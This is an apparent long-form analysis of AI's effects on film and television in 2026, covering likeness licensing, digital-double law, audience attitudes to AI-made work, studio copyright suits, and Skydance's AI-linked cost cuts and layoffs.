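Asking prices are public in China, where companies license people's faces for AI-made "micro-dramas", phone series with episodes a few minutes long. The person uploads photographs, proves their identity, signs an authorisation and names a price. An ordinary face can cost about 100 yuan ($15) for one short video, while some platforms set a minimum of 500 yuan and a few professional actors ask for as much as 10,000, according to *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026). The companies advertise quick money, but Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in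 ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) reports that users have seen few real gains.

### The law in late 2026

On a unionised American film, the actors' contract matters more than any statute. It requires the studio to get an actor's clear consent for a digital double, with a reasonably specific description of how the studio will use it. If the studio uses the double in the film it scanned the actor for, it generally pays for the days the actor would otherwise have worked, as in the fee example. Using the double in another film requires new consent and a new negotiation. Libnanews points out that the 2026 contract treats capturing a face, using the double and dubbing as separate matters, so consenting to a scan does not mean consenting to every use of it. The contract does not require consent in some cases, such as satire and some films about real people.

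California and New York have similar laws on contracts for digital doubles, both in force since January 2025. California's law, AB 2602, makes a clause about a digital double unenforceable if the double would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in agreeing to it. All three conditions have to be met, so a star whose lawyer negotiates a very broad clause may be stuck with it. The laws mostly help people who sign without a lawyer or union, and they set no minimum price.

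For 70 years after an actor's death, California's AB 1836 requires the heirs' consent to use a digital double in a film, series or recording, with exceptions such as documentary and parody. A studio that uses one without consent owes the heirs at least $10,000, or more if they can prove a larger loss. New York protects performers for 40 years after death and tightened its consent rules in December 2025. It also passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers, with fines of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 after that. The law largely exempts advertisements for films, so Skydance could put a synthetic performer in a trailer without a label if the character was also in the film.

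Other states have their own rules. Blake mentions Washington's rules and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices against AI copies. A film opens in every state at once, which is one reason actors and many studios want a single federal law.

The main proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which senators and representatives of both parties reintroduced in April 2025. It would give everyone a national right over digital copies of their voice and appearance, and require websites to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint. A licence could last at most ten years for a living adult and five years for a child. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

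Britain is relying on a union agreement for now. In December 2025, 99% of members who voted in a consultative ballot by Equity, the British performers' union, said they were prepared to refuse scanning on set. The agreement followed eleven months later. Producers will get permission only for a specific project, not "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026). This limit is close to what the star in the table would want.

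Two weeks later Equity published an open letter asking the British government for "personality rights" that would let people object to unauthorised copies of themselves. The signatories included Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Brian Cox, Cate Blanchett and Judi Dench. Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026) reports that Equity counted more than 5,000 of its members among the signatories, while The Guardian counted "more than two dozen". The Guardian may have counted only the famous ones.

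The letter's statement that "there are no protections in place" is too strong, since a British celebrity can already sue over a false endorsement and data-protection law restricts the use of face scans. But Britain has no general right over one's own likeness, and a union agreement binds only the producers it covers, so it can't stop a stranger from making the "malicious" deepfakes mentioned in the headline of Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026).

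### Stallone's avalanche

In October, Stallone said on the podcast The Overlap that AI was "here to stay" and that there would eventually be 20 Elvis avatars. He expected other artists to attack him for this, and said, "They're right, but we can't stop this avalanche" (Strange, 2026, *Elon Musk Now Owns a Slice of Your Favorite Hollywood Movies*).

Sylvester Stallone had in mind a film of his own that would be "half human, half AI". He had once proposed to play John Rambo at 18, using software to make him look young, and "everyone thought I was crazy", he said in The Express Tribune's *Sylvester Stallone reveals wild AI pitch to make him 18 again* (2025). Фильм Про reports that the film about the young Rambo is going ahead without him, with Noah Centineo in the role.

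That outcome is evidence against the avalanche. The producers had a willing star and technology that he considered good enough, and they still hired a younger actor. Stallone's version would have taken the part from that actor. If famous actors can play themselves at 18, there will be fewer parts like this one for people in their twenties and thirties. Stallone seems to expect a hard time for young actors, since he advised them to go into video games. But game companies use AI voices and digital doubles too, as the *Fortnite* case shows.

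Elvis is an odd example of people selling their images, because he died in 1977, before he could consider an AI copy, and the companies that control his estate do the selling. Twenty avatars might also be worth less than one. If the star in the fee example let her double appear in four extra films a year for $1 million each, and audiences grew so tired of her that her own $10 million fee fell by 40%, she would gain nothing.

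### Whether licensing is good for actors

Famous actors have sensible reasons to license a double. Unauthorised copies will appear anyway, and an official one gives the star something to sell and a clearer case against imitators. Some actors have had doubles made mainly to control how others use their likeness, according to SlashGear's *Hollywood Is Creating 'Digital Doubles' To Protect Actors From AI*. A double can also help someone who can no longer perform as before. Val Kilmer, who lost his natural voice after throat cancer, worked with a software company in 2021 to recreate it from old recordings. Fortune (2025) wrote that studio heads and agents "undoubtedly see dollar signs" in licensing voices and likenesses, so stars have reason to get independent advice before signing.

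These benefits depend on the performer being able to refuse an offer. The World of Chinese (2026) describes Dai, a 33-year-old actress with a production company in Hengdian, China's largest studio complex. She used to choose her own scripts, but micro-drama parts for live actors had become so scarce that she had not worked for weeks. She then received an offer of 500 yuan for her likeness, no higher than the minimum some platforms set for anyone's face. "Do I sell or not?" she asked her followers. If she accepted, her double could compete with her for the few remaining parts.

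American union members have better protection than Dai but face similar pressure. An unknown actor can refuse to let a studio reuse a scan, but the studio can then cast someone who agrees. Stars who sign such licences may unintentionally weaken unknown actors' position by making refusal look unreasonable. A star's digital double can also take work directly from a less famous performer. Strange would have preferred a human body double on Fincher's beach, so someone with Brad Pitt's build may have lost a day's pay.

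Even when someone consents to a digital double, the parties can disagree about what the consent covers. *An Actor Died. Months Later... His Voice Came Back* (Elmarhar, 2026) describes the case of Alain Dorval, Stallone's French voice for decades, who died in February 2024. ElevenLabs then cloned his voice for the French version of *Armor*, a Stallone thriller. His daughter, the politician Aurore Bergé, said that the family had agreed only to a test and had kept the right to approve the result. The two sides had talked but disagreed about what the family had allowed. A written description of the permitted use, of the kind California's law encourages, would probably have prevented the dispute.

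Even a precise contract helps only if the actor can find out about a breach. Vargas (2026) warns in *AI dramas need actors, so Chinese platforms are turning human faces* that contracts may offer little protection once a reusable likeness has left the marketplace where the person licensed it. A star has lawyers, and millions of fans who would notice a stolen double, but Dai would have to come across hers herself among thousands of micro-dramas.

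Child actors are in the weakest position, since their parents consent for them. Skydance now owns HBO, which is filming a *Harry Potter* series that it expects to take about ten years. The lead actors were about 11 when HBO chose them, and they may grow up faster than their characters. HBO would have an obvious reason to use digital doubles or de-aging, though it has not said that it will. An actor who is 20 when the series ends might not want the studio to keep a digital double of them at 11.

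## Handmade stories, "AI slop" and the value of franchises

HBO's *Harry Potter* series, a slow and expensive production of a very famous story, fits two predictions that Ellison made on the November call shortly before his "unlock" remark. He said that "in a world of AI slop", "truly handcrafted storytelling" would always earn a premium, and that franchises had never been more important. The reasoning behind both is probably that if anyone can generate a watchable video, such videos are worth little, and audiences will pay for what software can't supply.

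AI slop is abundant. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. That autumn, the video-software company Kapwing opened a YouTube account and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI slop. It also checked 15,000 popular channels and found 278 that published only slop, with 63 billion views between them. People evidently watch slop when it is free and the next video starts by itself, but that doesn't mean they would buy a ticket for it.

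Ellison's prediction is easy to agree with because he compared the best human work with the worst AI work. It is harder to say whether audiences will pay more for a film made without AI than for an equally good one made with it. The answer matters to Skydance because Ellison expects every department to use AI and did not say how much of it a "handcrafted" film can contain.

### What a premium would be worth

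Handmade work gains from a flood of cheap work only if people see the cheap work as a poor substitute. Music listeners mostly seem to. The French streaming service Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, a third of all new music on the service, but that they made up only about 0.5% of listening. But most new songs by humans also attract almost no listeners, so part of the gap between uploads and listening has nothing to do with AI.

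Handmade goods can also keep earning a premium while the industry that makes them shrinks. Cheap quartz watches reached the market in the 1970s, and employment in Swiss watchmaking fell from about 90,000 in 1970 to little more than 30,000 by the mid-1980s. Mechanical watches survived as luxuries and now bring in most of the industry's export income. Skydance has many films to sell and heavy debts to repay, so it needs large audiences as well as a premium.

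### The same story with a different label

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with more than 27,000 participants. In each, they gave people the same writing but told only some of them that AI had produced it. Readers who believed AI had written the text rated it about 6% lower on average. The penalty persisted when the researchers varied the kind of writing and how they described the AI's role.

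That is a dislike of the label, and people who share it can still like the work. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to tell AI-written poems from poems by famous poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, with 696 people, readers rated the AI poems higher on most qualities, although those told that a poem was AI-made gave it lower ratings.

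Readers give up nothing when they rate a story, so Martin Abel and Reed Johnson (2025) also measured what they would sacrifice to finish one. They had ChatGPT write a story in the style of Jason Brown and showed the first half to about 650 Americans. Half the participants knew that AI had written it, and the others thought Brown had. Those who knew found the story more predictable and less authentic. Yet both groups were willing to give up about the same amount of their pay, and to spend as much time on a dull typing task, to read the ending. Almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI.

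Surveys measure the attitude but not the behaviour. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. If they can't, any premium for human-made work will depend on honest labels.

Some producers already use such labels. The credits of *Pluribus*, Vince Gilligan's science-fiction series for Apple, include the line "This show was made by humans". Apple said the show became the service's most-watched programme, but viewers had chosen it before they saw the credits, and Gilligan was already famous for *Breaking Bad*.

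A short story is very different from a two-hour film with stars, so these effects don't translate directly into ticket sales. But the earlier example of a $65 million original film, on which AI saved $13.5 million, shows how large an effect would have to be to matter. If the film would otherwise have earned back exactly the $125 million spent on making and marketing it, an 11% fall in that return would cancel all of the saving, and a 6% fall would cancel more than half. If audiences behaved like Abel and Johnson's readers, who complained but paid the same, the studio would keep the whole saving.

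### Films and series that used AI

So far, using some AI hasn't stopped films and series from succeeding. *The Brutalist* faced criticism in January 2025 when its editor revealed that AI had improved the lead actors' Hungarian pronunciation. Adrien Brody still won the Oscar for best actor six weeks later, and the film took in about $50 million on a budget of around $10 million. Amazon counted 22 million viewers in the first 17 days of *House of David*, whose first season included dozens of AI-made shots.

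*El Eternauta* reached the top of Netflix's weekly list of non-English series in May 2025, but Sarandos didn't reveal until July that its building collapse was made with AI, so most of those viewers hadn't been told. The series is good evidence that an AI shot can pass unnoticed, but it doesn't show much about whether people mind when they know.

Fincher's use of AI was public before many people had seen *Cliff Booth*. Early viewers pointed to what they thought were signs of generative AI, and Fincher answered that only 5% of the film used re-recorded dialogue, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, a news aggregator that credits *Variety*. A reputation for using AI may make people look for flaws they would otherwise miss or blame on ordinary dubbing.

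Online anger is an unreliable measure of what most viewers think. When Coca-Cola remade its Christmas advertisement with AI in 2024, many artists attacked it, but ordinary viewers gave it close to the top score in tests by the research company System1.

Institutions have been stricter than audiences. Фильм Про reports that the Cannes film festival took a hard line on AI productions in 2026. The Writers Guild ended its long sponsorship of the Urbanworld festival because it accepted films made with AI. A prestige film that uses AI can therefore lose valuable institutional support even if ticket buyers don't care.

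### Ellison's two "proof points"

Ellison cited the summer box office and "our growing engagement on Paramount+" as "a few proof points" of the premium for handmade stories, but neither is a good test of that premium.

Paramount's summer hit, *PAW Patrol: The Dino Movie*, had no large AI-made film competing with it, so we can't tell what premium it earned over one. It is also a computer-animated film based on a toy company's television series, so "handcrafted" describes it only loosely. Competitors released the biggest summer films. Strange gives $2.5 billion for *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*. Disney puts the total for its five *Toy Story* films at more than $4 billion, and the first four had made a little over $3 billion, so *Toy Story 5* must have made about $1 billion. These results support Ellison's claim about franchises much better than his claim about craft.

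In its November letter to shareholders, Skydance forecast that weak results from Warner's films would more than cancel the improvement at Paramount in the last quarter of 2026. People made those films too, so human work doesn't guarantee a premium. The average ticket buyer chooses between particular films, not methods of production.

Paramount+ revenue grew by 21% in the third quarter, and revenue per subscriber grew by about 14%. The average number of subscribers therefore grew by only about 6% (1.21 / 1.14 ≈ 1.06). More than two thirds of the revenue growth came from earning more per subscriber, partly because of higher prices.

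None of this measures engagement, which normally means how long people watch. A service can have more subscribers who each watch less. Paramount+ also began showing the UFC's mixed martial arts fights in 2026, under a $7.7 billion deal, and a rise in viewing caused by the fights would be little evidence of better storytelling. The service had 82.2 million subscribers at the end of September, but the company will stop publishing the number each quarter, according to Manfredi.

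In the letter, Skydance calls itself the second-largest distributor by share of American television viewing, as measured by Nielsen in August 2026, but the largest is YouTube. YouTube's lead shows that people can value expensive programmes and still spend more time watching something else. It doesn't refute a price premium, because plenty of YouTube is skilled work and much of it is free.

### Why franchises might gain

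Nicholas Grous, an analyst at Ark Invest, made a fuller version of Ellison's argument a year earlier. He told Lichtenberg (2025), in *We’re not just going to want to be fed AI slop*, that audiences would divide entertainment into "pre-AI" and "post-AI" work and treat the older work as closer to "true art". Existing franchises like *Harry Potter* and *Star Wars* would gain value, much as the song catalogues of Bob Dylan and Bruce Springsteen have sold for huge sums. Grous also expected AI to produce so many videos that new creators and franchises would struggle to get noticed. Ark has invested in OpenAI, so it would profit if he is right about the growth of AI video.

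A familiar name helps people choose, and that help is worth more when there is more to choose from. Franchises also earn money from things a video model can't generate. Disney says *Toy Story* products bring in more than $1 billion a year in shops, and its parks have 19 attractions based on the films. Skydance has less of this business because it licenses Harry Potter to Universal's theme parks and doesn't own a comparable chain.

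However, franchises were already dominant before generative AI, so their present success isn't evidence that AI has made them more valuable. Not all of them do well, either. *Superman* took in $618 million in 2025 on a budget of $225 million, which Strange considers unimpressive beside Marvel's hits. Long-running franchises can also be the opposite of handcrafted. *NCIS*, a crime series in its 24th year, has earned $10 billion by Skydance's count, largely by delivering a reliable formula every week.

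If Grous is right that newcomers will find it harder to get noticed, the original films that Ellison promises are less likely to be hits, however little they cost.

The best way to reconcile Ellison's two hopes is to treat original films as the way to find new franchises. *The Terminator* was an original film that led to five sequels, two of which Ellison helped to produce. Looking for new franchises makes more sense as franchises become more valuable. In the $65 million example, the studio needed a 33% chance of a hit to break even. If one hit in four starts a franchise that later earns an extra $400 million in profit, each hit is worth another $100 million on average, and the required chance falls to 85/360, or about 24%.

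This would work only for some originals. A studio that wants sequels will prefer a story with a reusable monster to one with a conclusive ending. *Sinners* wouldn't fit well, because Coogler has said he didn't conceive it as a franchise, and his deal reportedly returns the rights to him after 25 years. A flood of AI videos would also cancel the whole benefit in the calculation if it lowered the chance of a hit by ten percentage points.

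### Who owns what AI makes

Ellison could have made a better argument for franchises by citing copyright. American copyright law protects only work with a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025 in a case brought by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal a year later.

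A studio does not lose the copyright in a whole film by using AI. The US Copyright Office said in January 2025 that a written prompt alone generally gives a person too little control to count as the author of the result, but that the law still protects what people write, change, select and arrange. In 2023 it had applied similar reasoning to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with pictures made using the image generator Midjourney. The author kept the copyright in the words and the arrangement of the pages but not in the individual pictures.

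If Skydance made an original horror film and took the monster's design straight from an image model, it would own the script, the filmed performances and the finished edit, so nobody could legally copy the film. But a rival might be free to put the same monster on a T-shirt or in a film of its own. That would be a minor loss for a single film but a serious one for a studio hoping to start a franchise, because the studio would be planning to reuse the character.

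DC can stop others from copying an AI-made picture of Batman, because the picture still contains the character that artists and writers created in 1939. The rule on human authorship therefore favours old franchises over new stories that rely on AI, which is the opposite of what Ellison says he wants from the technology.

The studio can easily avoid this problem by paying an artist to design the monster first, keeping the dated sketches and using AI only to animate it. A designer's wages for a few months are trivial compared with the value of a successful character, so Skydance has a strong financial reason to leave character design to people.

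### The suits against Midjourney and other AI companies

Old characters are worth more only if their owners can stop AI companies from supplying them to everyone. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later, so Skydance is now a party to the dispute. The court has combined the two cases. The studios object to Midjourney training on their pictures and letting users produce images of characters like Superman and Darth Vader.

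Midjourney's main defence is fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) lists what courts weigh: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market. Midjourney also accuses the studios of "unclean hands", meaning they have done the same thing, and has demanded details of their use of AI.

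A magistrate judge granted part of that demand in June, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*, although Grant describes the ruling as a denial. The studios must disclose generative AI that leads to "consumer-facing" pictures and video, but not all their internal experiments (Сизов, 2026, *Midjourney*). Midjourney asked the court to remove that limit, arguing that if a studio trains a storyboard model on other people's work without a licence, this shows that the industry regards such training as normal.

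That argument could become uncomfortable for Ellison, who told investors that Skydance was developing its own AI tools. He did not say what it had trained them on. If Skydance used only its own films and licensed material, the accusation would not apply to it.

The case is still in the evidence-gathering stage. On 29 September 2026 the magistrate judge approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and video used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). A named person must swear that nothing is missing. The studios should then be able to count how many of their images Midjourney used, instead of inferring the number from the models' output.

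In July, Midjourney also asked the court to narrow the case by rejecting the claim of contributory infringement, which would make it responsible for copying by its users. It cited a March Supreme Court decision that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios replied that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. By mid-October the judge had not ruled. Even if Midjourney wins this point, the studios can still argue that it infringed their copyrights directly.

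In a final ruling, a court might also accept training as fair use but forbid Midjourney to produce recognisable pictures of Superman. That would be close to ideal for Skydance, because toolmakers could train freely and Skydance would keep control of its characters. A complete victory for the studios would also protect the characters, but it might make the AI tools that Ellison is counting on more expensive. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, has said that they only want to end the copying, not to stop AI or close Midjourney.

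The same three studios sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, in September 2025. In February 2026, Paramount Skydance sent TikTok's owner, ByteDance, a legal warning over its video model Seedance. Cases brought by others may settle some of the law first. In October a judge let YouTube creators continue a suit over ByteDance's training methods, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. A group of artists is also suing Midjourney and three other companies, and the hearing that could decide their case without a trial is now due on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

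### Selling the characters to AI companies

A studio can also license its characters, as Disney tried to do in December 2025. It agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and to let users of the video generator Sora make clips with more than 200 of its characters. Grous thought Disney could watch which clips became popular and turn the best ideas into expensive productions. He also thought the chance of a similar deal helped explain why bids for Warner had risen so high.

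The deal ended after OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and Disney dropped the planned investment. The failure reflects OpenAI's priorities more than demand for the characters, but it weakens the case for counting licence fees as part of what Ellison bought.

Licensing films to train a private model has proved difficult too. In 2024 Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its library. A year later TheWrap reported that the library was too small on its own to produce a useful model. Skydance has more than 15,000 films and hundreds of thousands of hours of series, but a general video model learns from far more.

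AI slop can also earn studios money. Deadline reported in March 2025 that Warner and Paramount had claimed the advertising income from fake, partly AI-made YouTube trailers for their films, including *Superman* and *Gladiator II*, instead of having the trailers removed. Ellison now owns both studios, so his franchises have already earned something from the material he contrasts with handmade stories. YouTube closed the two main channels behind such trailers in December 2025.

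Copyright on the oldest characters will expire while the technology is still improving. The first version of Superman, who leaps over buildings but can't fly, enters the American public domain on 1 January 2034, and the first Batman follows a year later. Skydance will keep its trademarks and its rights in later versions, but anyone with a good video model will be able to make a film about the Superman of 1938 without the company's permission.

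## AI inside the company and the $6 billion savings plan

Skydance has promised to bring its debt under control by the end of 2029. Until then, AI will probably affect the company's accounts more through office work and programming than through films, because managers have included office work and programming in their savings plan but left AI in film production out of their forecasts.

### Tools, plans and hopes

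Skydance's clearest use of AI so far is in programming. On an August 2026 earnings call, two months before the Warner purchase closed, Ellison told analysts that AI had made programming projects about 50% more efficient on average, according to Paramount Skydance's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He did not name the tools or their makers, or explain how the company measured the gain.

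"50% more efficient" could mean that programmers finish 50% more work in an hour, so the same job takes a third less time, or that they need half the time. Writing code is only part of their job, alongside testing, meetings and working out what to build. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company employs 3,000 programmers at $250,000 a year each, for a total of $750 million. Cutting their time by a third would save $250 million a year. If the tools speed up only 40% of the work, the saving falls to $100 million.

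The table sorts what managers have described by how far along it is.

| Use | Stage | What managers have said about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI coding tools | In use | Projects are about 50% more efficient |
| Market data for choosing and advertising films | In use | Each marketing dollar brought in 11% more box office in 2026 than in 2025 |
| One platform for Paramount+, Pluto TV and BET+ | Largely finished | Better recommendations and a shared advertising system |
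| Oracle software for finance and other office work | Under way | The move should be essentially complete by the end of 2027 |
| One platform for Paramount+ and HBO Max | Planned | It should take about a year |
| AI for administration, purchasing and payments | Planned | No named tool or supplier |
| Personalised sign-up, and offers to keep subscribers | Planned | No date |
| Conversations with cartoon characters; fan-made *Star Trek* clips | Hope | No date |

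Several of these may involve little AI. Dennis Cinelli, the chief financial officer, came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. But he credited the marketing gain to a "data-driven approach", which could mean ordinary statistics. Films that audiences liked more would also bring in more for each marketing dollar, whatever software the marketers used.

Ellison's hopes for AI have changed little in a year. He again used the example of his daughter talking to a *PAW Patrol* dog, this time for ten minutes instead of 20, and added that *Star Trek* fans would be able to make a five-minute clip set on the bridge of the *Enterprise*.

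### What a single streaming platform would do

Streaming services recommend programmes largely by comparing viewers. If people who finish one hospital drama usually go on to the same second one, the software suggests it to others who finish the first. This is machine learning, an older kind of AI that finds patterns in data and doesn't need to generate anything. It works better with more data, and Ellison said in August that Paramount's services had kept their data in separate systems. Pluto TV therefore couldn't use what someone had watched on Paramount+ to decide what to show them.

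Adding HBO Max would help much more. The two paid services together have 203 million subscribers, 中金在线 reports. Ellison had called a similar total "gross", which suggests that it double-counts people who pay for both. The shared data would also help the company choose which advertisement to show each viewer.

Personalisation could be most valuable in keeping subscribers. If someone hasn't opened the app for three weeks, software can predict that they may cancel and offer them a discount. In an invented example where 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months. Lowering the rate to 4.5% would extend that to about 22 months and bring in 11% more revenue per subscriber, before the cost of the discounts.

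Skydance hasn't shown that its software does this yet. Paramount+ had its best quarter for keeping subscribers in spring 2026, before the company finished combining its older services. The service also had a hit series that quarter, *Dutton Ranch*, along with UFC fights and, in some countries, World Cup football.

### The Oracle contract

Oracle was the only office software supplier that managers named on the August call. Paramount was moving to Oracle Fusion, a set of online programs for accounting, staff records and purchasing. Andy Gordon, then chief strategy and operating officer and now Skydance's president, said the move would save "a ton of money". He estimated that Fusion, the combined streaming systems and lower spending on outside cloud providers would save roughly $200 million. Oracle sells AI features with Fusion, but Gordon didn't mention AI when he explained the savings.

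The Ellison family has an interest on both sides of the contract because Larry Ellison owns Oracle shares. News reports in July 2025 described talks over a deal worth about $100 million a year. The contract may well be sensible, since many large companies use Fusion and a merged company needs one accounting system anyway. Other shareholders would still want to know what Skydance pays and whether its independent directors compared rival offers.

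### What "$6 billion a year" means

In its November letter, Skydance promises "at least $6 billion in run-rate synergies within three years". A run rate is the yearly total implied by the current pace. If, on 1 December, the company closes an office that costs $12 million a year, its run-rate savings rise by $12 million immediately, but it saves only $1 million that calendar year.

Managers expect to reach 30% of the target by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028, according to 中金在线. That would put savings at an annual rate of $1.8 billion and then $4.2 billion. If the savings build up evenly, Skydance would save about $0.9 billion during 2027 and $3 billion during 2028.

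The plan also costs $4 billion in cash, of which the company expects to spend $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2027. Much of this kind of cost is normally severance pay, broken leases and new software. In 2027 the plan will therefore use more cash than it saves, and it will have roughly paid for itself only by the end of 2028. That leaves one year of net savings before the deadline for reducing the debt.

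More than 20 projects are under way. Skydance hasn't published a list, but it has divided the savings into four areas. The table combines the breakdown in Lang with 中金在线's account of the call.

| Area | Minimum yearly saving | Main measures | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head office and property | $2.2 billion | Combining departments, removing layers of management, giving up office space | Administrative work |
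| Technology | $1.4 billion | Merging streaming systems, computer systems and technical teams | Coding tools |
| Suppliers | $1.4 billion | Using fewer suppliers and negotiating cheaper contracts | Purchasing and payments |
| Marketing | $1 billion | Combining campaigns and promoting less | None named |

### From savings to debt repayment

Skydance can lower its leverage ratio from about eight to the target of three by earning more, owing less or both. Adding $6 billion in savings to yearly earnings of about $10 billion would lower the ratio only to five, so without other growth Skydance would still have to repay $32 billion to reach three.

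The ratio uses "adjusted" earnings, which usually leave out one-off costs such as severance. Layoffs therefore raise adjusted earnings without severance reducing them, although the company can't use the cash it spends on severance to repay lenders.

Skydance also expects to reach "investment-grade credit metrics". Investment-grade ratings are those above junk. Many insurers and pension funds buy mainly bonds with these ratings, so companies that have them can usually borrow more cheaply. But good metrics don't guarantee a better rating, because rating agencies also judge whether the business will last.

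Free cash flow is a stricter measure than adjusted earnings. It is the cash left after a company pays for running costs, interest, taxes and equipment, and severance does reduce it. Skydance aims for more than $10 billion a year in free cash flow by 2030. In August, Paramount Skydance forecast 2026 free cash flow of at least 10% of adjusted earnings, or about $390 million, before reorganisation costs. An analyst on the call put those costs at $800 million, which would make free cash flow negative.

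Managers expect the merged company to break even or do slightly better in 2027, after paying for that year's share of the savings plan. This makes the 2029 deadline look tight. The earlier estimate, which assumed that revenue and profit margins grow as planned, requires net debt to fall by about $20 billion. If 2027 contributes nothing, free cash flow would have to average $10 billion a year in 2028 and 2029, which managers forecast only for 2030. Dividends would come out of the same money. Skydance could close the gap by selling a business, but the plan it has described doesn't include a sale.

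### How much of the $6 billion comes from AI

As Lang points out, Skydance has given no figure for AI's contribution or for savings on labour. The plan includes AI alongside measures that would save money without it. For example, a company with two payroll departments can close one without any new software.

Ellison's previous merger suggests that AI isn't necessary for savings on this scale. He first expected to save $2 billion a year by combining his production company with Paramount and later raised the target to more than $3 billion. By August, managers expected to reach $2.7 billion by the end of 2026, about 9% of Paramount's revenue. Gordon explained how by describing plans to put cable and broadcast television under one management team, combine studios and share office services. He did not mention AI, although Ellison had praised it earlier on the same call.

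The new target is also about 9% of the merged company's revenue, but it will be harder to reach because Paramount has already made its easier cuts. If Warner has to supply nearly all of the $6 billion, the savings would equal about 15% of its revenue. In that case, AI may matter more once the duplicate departments are gone. Kreiz told analysts he wanted to redesign how people work as well as cut costs.

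In the programming example, coding tools save between $100 million and $250 million, or 2% to 4% of the $6 billion. AI for administrative work could save more, but a merged company would have trouble measuring how much. If two accounting teams of 50 people become one team of 60 with new software, nobody can say exactly how many of the 40 job cuts came from the software rather than the merger.

### Layoffs announced and expected

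On the day the merger closed, Ellison warned of "difficult decisions that affect our workforce" (The A.V. Club, *That's all, folks*, 2026). The company offered voluntary buyouts to some employees on 26 October, according to MyNewsLA's *Skydance Offers Some Employee Buyouts Following Warner Merger* (2026). It paired them with an order to return to the office (Keys, *Skydance mandates return-to-work, offers buyouts following Warner Bros acquisition*, 2026). Such an order can reduce staff without layoffs, because some people who live far away or have children to look after will take the buyout. About 600 people left Paramount under a similar offer in 2025.

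The first confirmed layoffs were small. On 9 November, the day Ellison praised AI's creative potential, the company laid off at least 25 people in its games division, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Skydance Games Cuts Staff Amid Reorg One Month After Warner Bros. Merger*.

A much larger number appeared on 3 December, when the *Los Angeles Times* cited an unnamed source who said Skydance had signalled to investors that it could cut as many as 8,000 jobs (Lang, 2026, *Skydance Could Cut Half Of Warner Bros. Jobs*). Later reports, including MyNewsLA's *Skydance Plans Broad Layoffs* (2026), rely on the same source. Skydance declined to comment to the newspaper. After publication, it disputed the number and called the report inaccurate, but gave no number of its own (Goldberg, 2026, *Warner Bros. Mood Glum Amid Skydance Layoff Chatter*). Warner employees told Goldberg that the mood was "grim".

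The reports compare the 8,000 jobs to half of Warner's workforce in the United States and Canada, but some of the cuts could fall on Paramount, which has many of the same departments.

Earlier estimates were lower. Los Angeles County's *Paramount Warner Merger March 17 2026 Motion Report Back* (2026) put about 2,495 jobs in the Los Angeles area and about 6,000 worldwide at potential risk, mainly in corporate, technology and property departments with duplicate roles. CVL Economics, the consultancy that surveyed executives about AI in 2024, estimated that the merger put 4,495 "job-years" at risk in the county. A job-year is one full-time job for one year, so a job lost for three years counts three times. MyNewsLA nevertheless describes a county estimate of about 4,500 as lost jobs. CVL's figure is exactly 2,000 higher than the county's local estimate, perhaps because it also covers film crews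 who would lose work if the company filmed less in Los Angeles.

If the source is right about 8,000, the cuts would go well beyond the duplicate roles the county counted. AI could explain some of the difference, but so could the decline of cable television or pressure from lenders. Cuts to duplicate jobs soon after a merger are probably due to the merger. AI would be a more likely cause if Skydance later cut jobs that had no duplicate, soon after giving the remaining staff new AI tools.

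Even 8,000 layoffs would save only $1.6 billion a year, just over a quarter of the target, assuming each job costs $200,000 in pay, benefits and taxes. But cheaper contracts can also lead to job losses at suppliers, whose employees aren't included in Skydance's count.

The expected timing resembles that of Paramount's layoffs after its 2025 merger. Those began 12 weeks after the merger with a first round of 1,000 people, according to Bloomberg's *Paramount Begins New Round of Layoffs After Skydance Merger* (2025). The company planned to lay off 2,000 people in total, according to *Paramount to lay off 2,000 workers shortly after merging with Skydance* from CBS News, which the company owns. Twelve weeks after the Warner deal closed is 29 December, and the main cuts are expected early in 2027, according to the reports. Skydance also plans to merge its two largest television studios in January,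 MyNewsLA reports.

### Paying lenders or growing

Skydance's forecasts give some support to the view that AI is mainly a way to service the debt. They include savings from AI in offices and programming in a cost-cutting plan, but leave out the extra revenue managers hope to earn by keeping streaming subscribers longer. Until the company reaches its debt target, any cash left after reinvestment and dividends will go to lenders. At an assumed average interest rate of 6%, its $87 billion of debt would cost $5.2 billion a year in interest, nearly as much as the savings plan is meant to produce.

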